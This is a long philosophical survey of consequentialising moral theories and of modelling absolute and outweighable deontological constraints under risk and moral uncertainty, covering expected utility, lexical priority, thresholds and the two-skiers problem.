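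Critics may say that a theory is simply Kantianism if respect for persons explains how it ranks outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies by comparing it with a religious theory on which right acts are those that God wills, and God, being good, wills whatever maximises happiness. Happiness explains what God wills, but the theory is not utilitarian, because its supporters would have to call torturing children for fun right if they learned that God willed it. Similarly, a theory can be consequentialist if an act's rightness depends directly on the ranking of outcomes, even if respect for persons explains that ranking.

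This comparison suggests asking whether respect for persons could forbid a killing even though you ought to prefer the outcome in which you commit it. Someone who accepts a quiet constraint, which governs acts but not preferences, thinks it could. If they are right, the consequentialised theory permits a killing that the Kantian theory forbids, so the verdicts do not match. If the duty and the preference can never diverge, it is unclear what the preference adds. Portmore can say that we need the preference to weigh respect against other ends, such as avoiding disaster. This is a reasonable answer for constraints that can be outweighed, but an absolute constraint never needs weighing, so there the preference seems to add nothing.

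### Rewriting theories in terms of duty

Consequentialising can also be done in reverse. In *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* (2013), Hurley treats whatever a consequentialist thinks makes outcomes better as a source of good reasons for action. On the resulting theory, people should perform the best action, which is the one that good reasons decisively support. Rational egoism, for example, is usually stated as the view that people should bring about the outcome that is best for them. On the "deontologised" version, they should do what they have the best reasons to do, and these reasons always favour what is best for them.

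The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to turn almost any theory into another. Utilitarianism, for example, becomes a Kantian theory if we say that an act is right because it shows proper respect for humanity, and that it shows such respect if and only if it maximises happiness. Few people would conclude that utilitarians are therefore Kantians. Hurley argues that consequentialising is equally uninformative, so the fact that a theory can be rewritten favours neither side.

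In Hurley's view, consequentialising seems to prove more than it does because the Compelling Idea is ambiguous. It could mean that performing the best action is always permissible, or that bringing about the best outcome is. Believers in rights can accept the claim about actions, since the best action may be to refrain from killing even if the outcome is worse. Hurley's *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not* (2017) argues that the claim about outcomes is a controversial interpretation of intuitive ideas and is not itself intuitive. If so, believers in constraints would have no paradox to resolve.

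The claim about actions is attractive partly because it has so little content. It is close to the claim that people may do what they have most reason to do, and it does not help anyone find out what that is. Hurley regards this lack of content as a virtue because rival theories need a shared starting point. It also means that anyone who believes in rights must still explain why the best action is to refrain.

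Deontologising, which means rewriting a consequentialist theory as a deontological one with the same verdicts, threatens Portmore's argument because that argument needs consequentialism to have a special appeal. It does not threaten Dreier's argument, because Dreier accepts that theories can be rewritten in either direction, as one would expect of notational variants.

### Two senses of bringing about an outcome

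Hurley's *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* (2024) traces the appeal of consequentialism to an ambiguity in what it means to bring about an outcome. Every successful act brings about an outcome in what Hurley calls the constitutive sense, since when you tell the truth, it comes about that you have told the truth. You bring about an outcome in the rationalising sense when you act in order to produce it and its value justifies the act. Flipping a switch to light a room does this, but telling the truth out of respect for someone does not seem to, because you are not trying to add a truthful statement to the world.

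The distinction bears on Portmore's argument that people who act intentionally always have an aim, and so should do whatever best achieves the aims they ought to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this view with the example of someone who runs just to run. On Hurley's account, the runner's aim is to run, which is different from making it the case that a run takes place. If Hurley is right, an argument from the nature of action to the ranking of outcomes needs the further premise that an act's justification always comes from the value of its outcome, and believers in side-constraints have no reason to grant that premise.

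In the book, Hurley also withdraws an earlier concession that consequentialists could match the verdicts of Kantian and Aristotelian theories. Derek Parfit imagined a vicious gangster who pays for a cup of coffee out of pure self-interest. The gangster does the right thing, but Aristotle distinguished doing a just act from acting justly, which requires choosing the act for its own sake. On Hurley's reading, Kant also recognised duties that people fulfil only if they act from respect for the moral law. A ranking based only on whether the gangster pays will miss the verdict that he acts wrongly. A modeller can fix this by including the gangster's reasons in the outcome. Hurley objects that the best outcome is then simply whatever results from acting for the right reasons, so the ranking explains nothing.

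This argument matters less for rights than for virtue. It assumes that "acting rightly" is a verdict on the act, but T. M. Scanlon, himself a critic of consequentialism, treats it as partly an assessment of the agent. Hurley, following the Kant scholar Barbara Herman, accepts that Kant's duties of right require only outward conformity. The duty not to kill seems to be one of these. If you refrain from killing someone only because you fear prison, you have still respected their right to life, and a ranking that ignores your motive gives the correct verdict.

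In *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, a review published in *Utilitas* in March 2026, Cummiskey found the reply to consequentialisers convincing. But Cummiskey, who defends a Kantian form of consequentialism, objects that the book does not refute consequentialism as a whole, since many consequentialists do not argue from the possibility of rewriting theories. Shelly Kagan, for example, examines the proposed justifications for constraints one by one, and the ambiguity in "bringing about" does not obviously affect that approach. Cummiskey also accuses Hurley of begging the question against Philip Pettit, who thinks that consequentialists should encourage dispositions to honesty, respect and friendship. Hurley says the resulting reasons are of the wrong kind, and Cummiskey finds no argument for this. These criticisms limit what the book achieves, but they do not justify the inference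 from matching verdicts to consequentialism.

### A useful model

Since Dreier accepts that theories can be rewritten in either direction, he needs some reason to prefer the consequentialist form. He appeals to its usefulness. This is the pragmatic argument, which Peterson and Colyvan, Cox and Steele also make:

1. A consequentialised theory gives the original theory's verdicts, even if it hides the reasons for them.
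2. Putting theories in this form makes useful tools and comparisons available.
3. These benefits outweigh the costs.
4. So it is worth representing theories this way.

Someone who believes in rights can accept the argument, because it does not imply that consequentialism is true. It is also compatible with either of the other two arguments.

Peterson thinks consequentialising makes it possible to distinguish theories that evaluate acts from theories that evaluate rules, actual consequences from expected ones, and single decisions from sequences of decisions. Schroeder doubts that these distinctions are both valuable to believers in rights and unavailable without consequentialising. He finds Seth Lazar's proposal more promising. Lazar wants to consequentialise a rights theory only to work out what it implies when people have imperfect information.

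Matching a theory's verdicts about outcomes that are sure to happen is not enough to determine how a model should rank gambles. Suppose a theory ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*. The scores 10, 9 and 0 match this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. Now compare *y* with an even chance of *x* or *z*, which has an expected value of 5 under both sets of scores. The model ranks *y* above the gamble if *y* scores 9, but below it if *y* scores 1. The modeller has to make a further moral judgement to choose the scores.

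The common format can also influence which questions people ask. *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010), by Colyvan, Cox and Steele, concludes that standard decision theory is neither exclusively consequentialist nor necessarily ethically neutral. They ask how a believer in duties would rank an act that is equally likely to fulfil an obligation or to be morally neutral. Schroeder answers that some Kantians would reject the question because they evaluate an act by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. The maxim either satisfies the obligation or does not, whatever happens afterwards.

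Schroeder adds that a format affects which ideas look simple. A moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong, is easy to state but can take complicated mathematics to represent in a consequentialist model. Theorists who work in that format may then avoid moral dilemmas because they are awkward to model, which is a poor reason for thinking that they do not exist. The format may still be worth using, but its defenders have to show that its benefits outweigh these drawbacks in the case at hand.

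### Theories that fit the same data

Dietrich and List compare the dispute with one in the philosophy of science. W. V. Quine argued that different scientific theories can fit all the same observations. Instrumentalists, who think the main purpose of a theory is to fit the observations, think it matters little which of these theories we choose. Realists think at most one of them gives the true explanation. Dreier's position resembles instrumentalism, with verdicts in place of observations. Portmore and Kamm are more like realists who disagree about which explanation is true. Dietrich and List think anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should want a model to represent them, so their own model includes the properties that make acts right.

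The comparison depends on what counts as data in ethics. If two scientific theories agree about every possible observation, no observation can decide between them. But two moral theories that permit exactly the same acts can still disagree about other things people have firm convictions about, such as what you should regret and whom you should apologise to.

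## Absolute prohibitions under risk

The models so far have mostly assumed that people know the outcome of each alternative. In practice, a driver might hit a pedestrian, and a jury might convict an innocent defendant. An absolute constraint against killing innocent people forbids an act that is certain to kill one, but it is unclear whether it also forbids an act with a 1% chance of doing so. Every simple answer has an unwelcome consequence, and some critics reject absolute constraints for this reason.

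### Expected utility and continuity

Expected utility theory is the standard model of choice under risk. It ranks acts by the expected value of their outcomes, measured in utility:

EU(*a*) = the sum, over all possible outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The model selects the acts with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a skin complaint with drug A, which will partly relieve it, or with drug B or C, one of which will cure the patient completely and the other of which will kill the patient. The doctor can't tell which. If partial relief has a utility of 90, a cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others has 0, so the doctor should prescribe A, despite knowing that one of the other drugs would do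 better.

Under risk, the distances between utilities matter as well as their order, so decision theorists need to justify the numbers they use. They usually justify them with a representation theorem, which shows that if a ranking of gambles meets certain conditions, there is a utility function whose expected values rank the gambles in the same order.

One of the conditions, continuity, is hard to reconcile with absolute constraints. If *x* is better than *y*, and *y* is better than *z*, continuity requires some gamble between *x* and *z* to be exactly as good as *y*. This implies that however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth accepting for a modest benefit. Suppose you could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache. Continuity implies that the trip is worth making if the chance of killing a pedestrian on the way is small enough. Most people who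 drive seem to agree. But Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, points out that many would also say a minor benefit never justifies any risk of something terrible, so continuity is not obviously a requirement of reason.

### From certain outcomes to risky ones

Under certainty, an ordinary utility function can represent an absolute constraint. Let *w* be the total welfare in an outcome, which can be any number. The formula *w*/(1 + |*w*|) keeps outcomes in the same order but gives them all values between −1 and 1. An outcome's utility is this value if the agent does not violate the constraint, and this value minus 3 if the agent does. Violating outcomes then score between −4 and −2, below all the others, however much welfare they contain.

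Now suppose that refraining would leave welfare at 0, which has a utility of 0. Another act would raise welfare to 9, which has a utility of 0.9, but has a probability *p* of violating the constraint. If it does, the utility is 0.9 − 3 = −2.1. The act's expected utility is therefore

0.9 × (1 − *p*) − 2.1 × *p* = 0.9 − 3*p*

The act's expected value is above 0 whenever *p*, the probability of killing an innocent person, is below 0.3, so the model permits an act with a 29% chance of doing so. Raising the penalty from 3 to 3,000 lowers the limit to 0.03%, but with any finite penalty, the benefit still outweighs a small enough risk of violation.

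An absolutist who finds this unacceptable could rank acts by their probability of violation first, and use expected welfare only to break ties. No function that gives each act a single real number can record this order. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954, and the argument is short:

1. For every probability between 0 and 1, take two acts with that probability of violation, one of which has more expected welfare. The function must give this act a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
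2. Both acts with a lower probability of violation rank above both acts with a higher one. So the gaps for different probabilities do not overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, and gaps that do not overlap contain different fractions. So there must be at least as many fractions as there are probabilities.
4. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the function cannot exist.

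A modeller can still number a finite list of acts from worst to best. The difficulty arises when a model is meant to cover every probability.

### Testing the candidates

Absolutists could give violations infinite disvalue, as Colyvan, Cox and Steele do in one of their models. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so a 1% chance of a violation is as bad as a 99% chance. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that would all cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death has infinite disvalue, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor may prescribe any of them. If fulfilling a duty also has infinite value, expected values can be undefined. Tarsney notes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that if every act has some chance of fulfilling a duty and some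 chance of violating one, every expected value is infinity minus infinity.

Lexical priority removes these ties. The modeller gives each outcome two numbers, one for violations and one for welfare, and calculates the expected value of each separately. Welfare counts only when two acts have the same expected violations. The doctor must now prescribe the safest medicine. But even a tiny difference in the probability of a violation settles the choice. If one policy has a 1% chance of killing an innocent person, and another has a 1.0001% chance but would also cure a million people of a painful disease, the agent must choose the first policy, which cures nobody. Two acts rarely have exactly the same probability of violation, so welfare would rarely affect the choice.

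An absolute constraint could be defined to forbid only acts that are certain to violate it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that almost nothing is certain, so the constraint would almost never apply. If constraints instead forbade every act that had any chance of violating them, an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid almost everything, because almost anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten.

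A threshold avoids both extremes, for example by forbidding any act with more than a 5% chance of violating the constraint and judging all other acts by their consequences. A bounded utility function, like the earlier one that kept welfare between −1 and 1, has a similar effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives has a total value of at most 100 and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, so nobody may run more than a 10% risk of killing, however many lives could be saved.

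The table compares these rules, assuming in the last two columns that a completely safe alternative is available.

| Rule | Choice between a 1% and a 99% chance of violation, all else equal | One-in-100-million chance, for a huge benefit | 99% chance, for a huge benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite disvalue | Either permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lexical expected value | Only the 1% chance permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
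| Only certain violations forbidden | Constraint does not apply | Permitted | Permitted |
| 5% threshold | Only the 1% chance permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Bounded welfare, 10% limit | Only the 1% chance permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The threshold and the bounded function do best here. A threshold seems arbitrary, though, since it is hard to see why the limit should be 5% and not 4%. It also gives poor guidance when every alternative exceeds it. If one alternative has a 10% chance of killing someone and the only other has a 90% chance, a 5% threshold forbids both, although the first is plainly less bad. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that any fixed limit on the riskiness of acts leads to this result.

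### The two skiers

Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a more serious problem for thresholds. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory permits you to kill people who are deliberately attacking others, but absolutely forbids you to kill anyone who threatens others without realising it. You are not sure which kind of threat either skier poses.

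Suppose you must be at least 95% confident that someone is guilty before you may shoot them. You are 96% confident that each of two skiers is guilty, and whether one is guilty has no bearing on whether the other is. You may therefore shoot either one. But your confidence that both are guilty is only 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so it seems that you may not shoot both. With higher confidence in each skier's guilt, the same problem arises with a larger number of skiers. If you were 99.9% confident about each, it would arise with the fifty-second.

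If each shot is judged separately, you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe. Killing both with one bullet would be a single act with an almost 8% chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold would forbid it.

Huemer derives the problem from a general principle. If you may do A whether or not you do B, and you may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that is made safe by cutting either of two wires but goes off if both are cut. Someone could reject the principle by saying that shooting one skier uses up your allowance of risk. Huemer replies that any large criminal justice system would then be impermissible, because over millions of trials it is almost certain to punish someone innocent. If each person had a separate allowance, the evidence needed for a conviction would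 depend on who was on the jury. Jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need to be 99% sure the next time, while other jurors would need to be only 95% sure.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answer that constraints protect people individually. You owe it to each skier not to shoot unless you are confident enough of that skier's guilt, and you owe nothing more to the pair. If you are confident enough about each, you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This view fits the earlier account of rights as claims that particular people hold, and it explains why a court may convict many defendants even though it will probably make a mistake eventually.

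Huemer points out that the problem returns when several separate risks fall on the same person. He also describes a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save far more people than it would kill. Suppose no innocent person may face more than a 10% risk of being killed.

| Tactic | Greatest risk to any one innocent person | Innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
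| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 10.1% chance of one | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all combatants or all innocent | 10% | 10% chance of 500 | May be permitted |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent residents | 10% | One million for certain | May be permitted |

The rule forbids the least harmful tactic and may permit the destruction of a city. *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) gives a starker example. Driving to a shop would release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person, and everyone in the world is equally likely to be the victim. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, yet you surely may not make the trip to buy running shoes. You know that your act will give somebody a complaint against you, even though you don't know who. So the individual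 approach solves the skier case but permits too much when the victim is unknown.

Tarsney suggests that absolutists should judge each choice separately and count killing both skiers with one bullet as two choices, since you could have spared either of them. This removes the odd difference between one bullet and two. But if your only alternatives are to shoot both or neither, you face one choice with almost an 8% risk, and you must let all twenty people die. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but argues that absolutists have to draw some unattractive line. If one person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then presumably:

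- A thousand people may each run such a risk, for different groups of ten.
- One person may do so a thousand times.
- That person may take all the risks at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or one master button.
- The person may press the master button even if it is the only one, so that the risks are no longer separate choices.
- The person may press it even if it is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people, and even if their names are known.

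The last step permits killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept. Tarsney thinks the least implausible step to reject is the move from a thousand separate choices to a single choice.

A bounded utility function does not avoid the difficulty either. Suppose the total value of saving people can never reach 1, and that saving the first ten is worth 0.6 and saving ten more adds 0.2. Killing an innocent person has a value of −10, so a shot with a 4% chance of doing so loses 0.4 in expected value. Shooting one skier then has an expected value of 0.2, and shooting both has an expected value of 0. You should therefore save one group and let the other die, although the groups are equally large and the evidence is equally good. Martin Smith objects that bounded functions in this way give different weight to different people's wellbeing. Lee-Stronach defends them by arguing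 that doing good counts for less when it requires doing wrong. This might explain why no amount of happiness justifies torturing a child, but you are probably not wronging either skier, so it does not clearly explain why saving the second group should count for less.

### Ignoring very small risks

Lee-Stronach believes that lexical priority can solve the problem, and sets out conditions that an adequate rule should meet. For example, it must permit some acts that might violate a constraint and forbid some that might not. It must favour the less wrongful of two equally good acts. It must also give the same verdict on a set of acts whether we describe them one by one or as a whole. Lee-Stronach proves that the lexical rule meets all these conditions.

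The proof is only partly reassuring, because the condition that some risks are permissible is easy to satisfy. The lexical rule satisfies it by permitting a risky act when every alternative is at least as risky, but the rule still forbids you to drive to the pharmacy if staying at home is slightly safer.

Smith reports that Lee-Stronach proposed a remedy in 2018: leaving out of the model any outcome whose probability falls below some very low level. The trip to the pharmacy then counts as harmless, and the benefit of curing the headache determines the choice. Smith adopts the idea but keeps the improbable outcomes in the model and ignores them only when calculating what to do, because new evidence can make them important. Suppose that three outcomes have probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%, and you ignore anything below 0.1%. If you learn that the most likely outcome will not happen, the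 probability of the least likely one rises to 1%, which is too high to ignore, but a model that had left it out could not bring it back.

The cut-off can also make the model break down. In Smith's example, your friend has a headache and you have ten million pills that look alike, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. If you ignore probabilities below one in five million, the model permits you to hand over a pill. But if the modeller lists a separate outcome for each pill your friend might take, every outcome has a probability of one in ten million, so the cut-off excludes them all and leaves nothing to evaluate. Smith's solution is to decide which risks are negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. This requires a judgement about what is normal, which cannot be derived from the probabilities.

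Small risks also add up, just as the risks from the two skiers do. A company that makes a hundred million deliveries, each with a negligible chance of killing someone, will probably kill someone.

Huemer concludes that absolutists should give up infinite weights and accept constraints that can be outweighed, so that a probability *p* of violating a constraint with weight *W* counts as *p* × *W*. His argument is strong against rules that combine absolute priority with a fixed probability threshold. It does not refute an absolutist who is willing to accept the lexical rule and its demands, though few people could live by that rule.

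### The right to enforce rights

The strictest view forbids any act that might infringe someone's rights if another available act certainly would not. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, argues that this view defeats its own purpose. Cote finds support for the view in Nozick, who held that if an act would infringe a person's rights unless some condition holds, anyone who does not know that it does may not do the act.

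This view conflicts with the sure-thing principle, an axiom of Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory. Suppose you must choose between a cautious act and a bold one, and that if it rains, either act will infringe someone's rights. If it stays dry, the cautious act will infringe nobody's, while the bold act probably won't either and would bring great benefits. Neither act is certain to be safe, so the strict view does not rank one above the other, and if everybody prefers the bold act you should choose it. Suppose instead that both acts would be harmless in the rain. The cautious act is now completely safe, so the strict view requires it. The sure-thing principle forbids this reversal, because the two acts still have the same result as each other if it rains, and their possible results if it stays dry have not changed.

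Committed absolutists might give up Savage's axioms, but Cote thinks they face a worse problem with enforcement. People normally have a right to defend themselves, and states punish offenders and make them compensate their victims. These practices all sometimes harm innocent people, whereas somebody who does nothing infringes nobody's rights. The strict view therefore forbids almost all enforcement, which leaves people with rights that nobody may protect. If absolutists relax the view to allow enforcement, they admit that other considerations can justify risking a violation. Cote sees no good reason why such considerations could never justify a violation that is certain to occur, and proposes weighing disrespect for rights against welfare.

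The argument against the strict view is convincing, but the argument against relaxing it is weaker. Cote argues that the usual explanations of constraints, such as respect for persons, give no reason to treat risk differently from certainty. But an absolutist could hold that knowingly punishing an innocent person shows a kind of disrespect that a fair trial does not, even if the trial ends in a mistake. This reply depends on imposing a risk being a different kind of act from causing the harm, rather than a smaller amount of the same wrong.

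### Judging maxims instead of gambles

Tenenbaum argues that killing and risking killing are different kinds of act, and that looking for the right way to combine probabilities and values reflects a misunderstanding of Kantian ethics. For Kant, moral evaluation applies first to the maxim a person acts on. A prohibition on killing therefore applies to acts of killing, not to states of affairs in which a killing has taken place. Expected utility theory evaluates acts by the probabilities and values of their outcomes. If a moral rule applies directly to the act, there is no outcome value to multiply by a probability.

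On this view, killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk fall under separate rules. You might be forbidden to kill, permitted to endanger people only for a very significant good, and permitted to impose trivial risks for small goods. The boundaries between these categories need not follow the probability of death. Tenenbaum imagines being such a terrible shot that firing at someone from ten metres away is less likely to kill them than giving them a lift in a car. Even so, only the shooting counts as endangering them.

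Tenenbaum also rejects continuity. Suppose it is impermissible to shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running towards the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre further away would slightly reduce the risk to the bystander, but surely this could not make the shot permissible. Continuity implies that in some cases such a tiny change does make a forbidden shot permissible. Tenenbaum admits that it is hard to explain how a long series of tiny changes can do so, but anyone who uses a vague idea such as "endangering" has this problem.

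Defenders of absolute constraints have also tried to avoid probabilities by appealing to intention, since people seem to know what they intend even when they do not know what will happen. Huemer replies with the case of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot could deny aiming to kill innocent people as such, because the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. To reject this excuse, we have to say that it is wrong to kill people intentionally when there is good reason to believe they are innocent. We then have to say how good the reason must be, which is again a question about probability.

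Tenenbaum uses knowledge instead of probability, so there are no percentages to multiply. You may shoot the skiers if and only if you know that each is guilty. But someone can know each of many claims without knowing that all of them are true. A soldier might know of each target that it is legitimate, and also know that in a long war some of these judgements will probably be mistaken. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be impermissible even if each act in it is permissible, because carrying out the series can be a different kind of act. Running a criminal justice system, for example, differs in kind from conducting one trial. Firing many guns at Mary, each with a small chance of killing her, does not differ in kind from firing one gun with a large chance of killing her.

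The objection shows that a Kantian's reasons cannot be derived from a calculation of expected utility, but it leaves open whether some calculation could match the Kantian's verdicts. Tenenbaum grants that a sufficiently complicated function might. But the modeller would first have to use the moral theory to work out which acts count as endangering someone and which series of acts belong together, so nearly all of the function's correct verdicts would depend on that theory.

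### Doubting the constraint itself

People can also be uncertain about morality. Suppose you can save five people by killing one, and you think it equally likely that utilitarianism is true and that killing is absolutely forbidden. To calculate an expected value across both theories, you would have to compare four additional deaths according to utilitarianism with one violation according to the absolutist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one of the central problems in the field, because it is unclear what could make such a comparison true. Giving the violation infinite disvalue makes the problem worse, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the absolutist theory is right would then rule out the killing. Following the theory you find most likely can mean ignoring a 49% chance of doing something terrible.

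Tarsney uses a weaker test that needs only a ranking of outcomes, not the distances between them. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. Suppose you have tickets to a game this afternoon but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above every other outcome, and breaking one ranks below them all. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. The table gives the probability that each act turns out at least as well as each level.

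| | Breaking a promise | 5 | 20 | Keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint, if a promise is 50% likely | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go to the game, if a promise is 50% likely | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Paint, if a promise is 49% likely | 100% | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| Go to the game, if a promise is 49% likely | 100% | 51% | 51% | 0% |

At 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level of value, so dominance requires you to help Petunia. At 49%, the game is more likely to reach a value of 20, so dominance no longer requires it. This gives the threshold a justification, but a judge who sentenced people with a 49% chance of being innocent would be monstrous. Tarsney responds that dominance sets only a minimum level of caution, and that other principles could demand more.

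The same reasoning applies if you remember agreeing to help but were on strong painkillers at the time, and doubt whether such a promise binds you. Tarsney takes this as evidence that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated the same way. In the example, valid promises still bind absolutely, but we can extend the method to someone who doubts that there are any constraints. In the case of the five and the one, if we rank refraining highest and killing lowest on the absolutist theory, with the utilitarian values in between, then refraining dominates killing exactly when you are at least 50% confident in the absolutist theory.

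This result depends on treating refraining from murder as supremely good rather than merely not wrong. If refraining is only neutral when the absolutist is right, killing is the only act with any chance of the best outcome, so refraining never dominates it unless you are certain of the constraint. Most people do not think they do something supremely good whenever they refrain from murder. Tarsney has argued elsewhere that the assumption is unnecessary if people are uncertain enough about other things that affect the value of their options, and that the threshold can then fall close to zero. But the threshold would also depend on how serious the violation is and how much must be given up to avoid it, which brings back the problem of comparing the two theories.

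## Outweighable constraints and permissions to do less than the best

Someone who gives up absolute constraints, as Huemer recommends, can model a constraint with a single finite number. This handles risk fairly well, but it can't represent prerogatives, which are permissions to do less than the best. To include them, a modeller has to change the rule for choosing as well as the ranking.

### A finite weight for each violation

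Suppose a theory forbids killing an innocent person unless doing so saves at least 1,000 others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests counting a killing as 1,000 times worse than letting someone die. An expected utility calculation then extends the constraint to risky acts. For example, opening a gate would save 200 people from a flood, but the released water might kill one innocent person downstream. Leaving the gate shut scores −200, and opening it scores −1,000 times the probability of the killing.

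| Chance of killing | Open the gate | Leave it shut | Opening the gate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1,000 | −200 | Forbidden |
| 50% | −500 | −200 | Forbidden |
| 20% | −200 | −200 | Permitted |
| 5% | −50 | −200 | Required |

If the gate would save only 20 people, the two options would tie at 2% instead of 20%. The modeller therefore doesn't need to choose a separate probability threshold.

A finite weight also gives consistent verdicts about the two skiers. If killing an innocent person counts as 200 deaths, a shot with a 4% chance of doing so has an expected harm equivalent to 8 deaths and saves 10 people. Shooting both skiers has an expected harm equivalent to 16 deaths and saves 20 people, however many bullets you use.

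Weighting a constraint is difficult because one number has to determine both how strong the constraint is when a killing is certain and how cautious people must be when it is not. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, considers a constraint that people may not violate even to save a million lives, so its weight must exceed a million. Now suppose that an act would save 10,000 people, and that you think there is a 1% chance that a constraint of this kind forbids it, because a few morally sensitive people believe so. One per cent of more than a million is more than 10,000, so you must let the 10,000 die. Pruss finds this very implausible. A modeller could set moral doubts aside, but a 1% chance of killing someone gives the same result. Lowering the weight enough would avoid this result, but it would also weaken the constraint when the killing is certain.

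Kamm's alternative replaces the weight with an absolute constraint that has the limit of 1,000 written into it. It agrees with the finite weight about any single killing that is certain, but it does not imply that killing two people requires saving 2,000. It also does not settle whether you may take a 5% chance of killing one person to save 200. Such risks need a separate rule, and choosing that rule raises the problems that absolutists face. Kamm's alternative may also make it harder to explain why you would owe the victim's family compensation after killing one person to save 1,000, because the right never forbade that killing.

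### Expected value without consequentialism

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar tries to give deontologists, who believe in constraints and prerogatives, a general theory of choice under risk. Lazar rejects the two most familiar arguments for maximising expected utility. One is that doing so brings the best results in the long run, but deontologists do not think that good results always justify the means. The other relies on representation theorems, but these require only consistency, which a deeply immoral person can also have.

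Lazar keeps two assumptions from decision theory. "Ranking" is the assumption that we can compare the reasons for and against our acts, at least within one dimension. "Linear Discounting" is the assumption that a reason counts in proportion to the probability that it applies. Neither is about good outcomes. An act's utility here measures how strongly reasons support it if the world is a certain way. Those reasons can be agent-relative, which allows for constraints.

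This claim to use expected value without consequentialism is fair. The numbers resemble an agent-relative ranking of outcomes, but they measure reasons for acting, which need not be reasons for preferring an outcome. They could be used by someone who accepts a quiet constraint, which applies to what people do but not to what they hope will happen.

Lazar's defence of Ranking is less secure, because it assumes that if a benefit outweighs a small risk, there must be some larger risk that exactly balances it. Suppose you could save a national park by setting off a bomb that might kill an innocent person, and that natural beauty and innocent life are incomparable. Lazar argues that if the park outweighed a 1% risk of the killing, we could raise the risk until the two balanced, which would make them comparable. Incomparable values would therefore have to remain incomparable however small the risk,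 and since almost any act carries some such risk, we could hardly ever choose rationally. But someone who rejects continuity can say that the park outweighs a trivial risk and is incomparable with a serious one.

In Linear Discounting, probabilities represent our evidence and utilities represent our moral reasons, so Lazar thinks that any moral reason to treat risk differently belongs in the utilities. For instance, he holds that a soldier who kills an innocent person acts more wrongly the more likely it seemed beforehand that the victim was innocent. We could model this by replacing the fixed weight of 1,000 with 500 + 500*p*, where *p* is the probability of the violation. A certain violation still has a disutility of 1,000, but a 10% chance of one has an expected disutility of 0.1 × 550 = 55 instead of 100.

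Orthodox expected utility theory does not allow this, because it requires an outcome's utility to be independent of its probability. Lazar also accepts that adjusting utilities can reproduce any verdicts reached by discounting probabilities differently. Linear Discounting by itself therefore rules out no verdicts, and is better understood as a proposal about how to explain them.

### Whether to multiply a duty by a probability

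Tenenbaum agrees that the degree of risk matters. In one example, you can take a truck of food to a starving town by driving across farmland where you could not see any children playing in your path. If the chance of hitting a child makes this wrong, it is still wrong in the school holidays, when more children are about. If you must drive across during the harvest, when strict rules keep children away, you must still do so if the famine gets worse. These judgements show that a greater risk of harm cannot make a forbidden act permissible and that a greater chance of doing good cannot cancel a requirement, but not that we should multiply probabilities by values.

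The product of a value and a probability has a clear meaning for someone who wants to produce as much value as possible. Tenenbaum asks what that product means for someone who thinks lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect. That view doesn't imply that an act with a 30% chance of being a lie is 30% as disrespectful as a lie.

In another case, three people are drowning in each of two bays, and you have a 98% chance of reaching the right-hand bay by boat in time and a 97% chance of reaching the left-hand one. Tenenbaum thinks that you may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance. A model could permit this by ignoring small differences in expected value. But if there were 300 people in each bay, the difference would be three expected lives, and a model that ignored a difference that large would also have to let you save one person instead of three. Ignoring small proportional differences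 would avoid this, but it might permit you to save 10,100 people when you could certainly save 10,200. Lazar could answer that fairness is itself a reason, and include it in the utilities.

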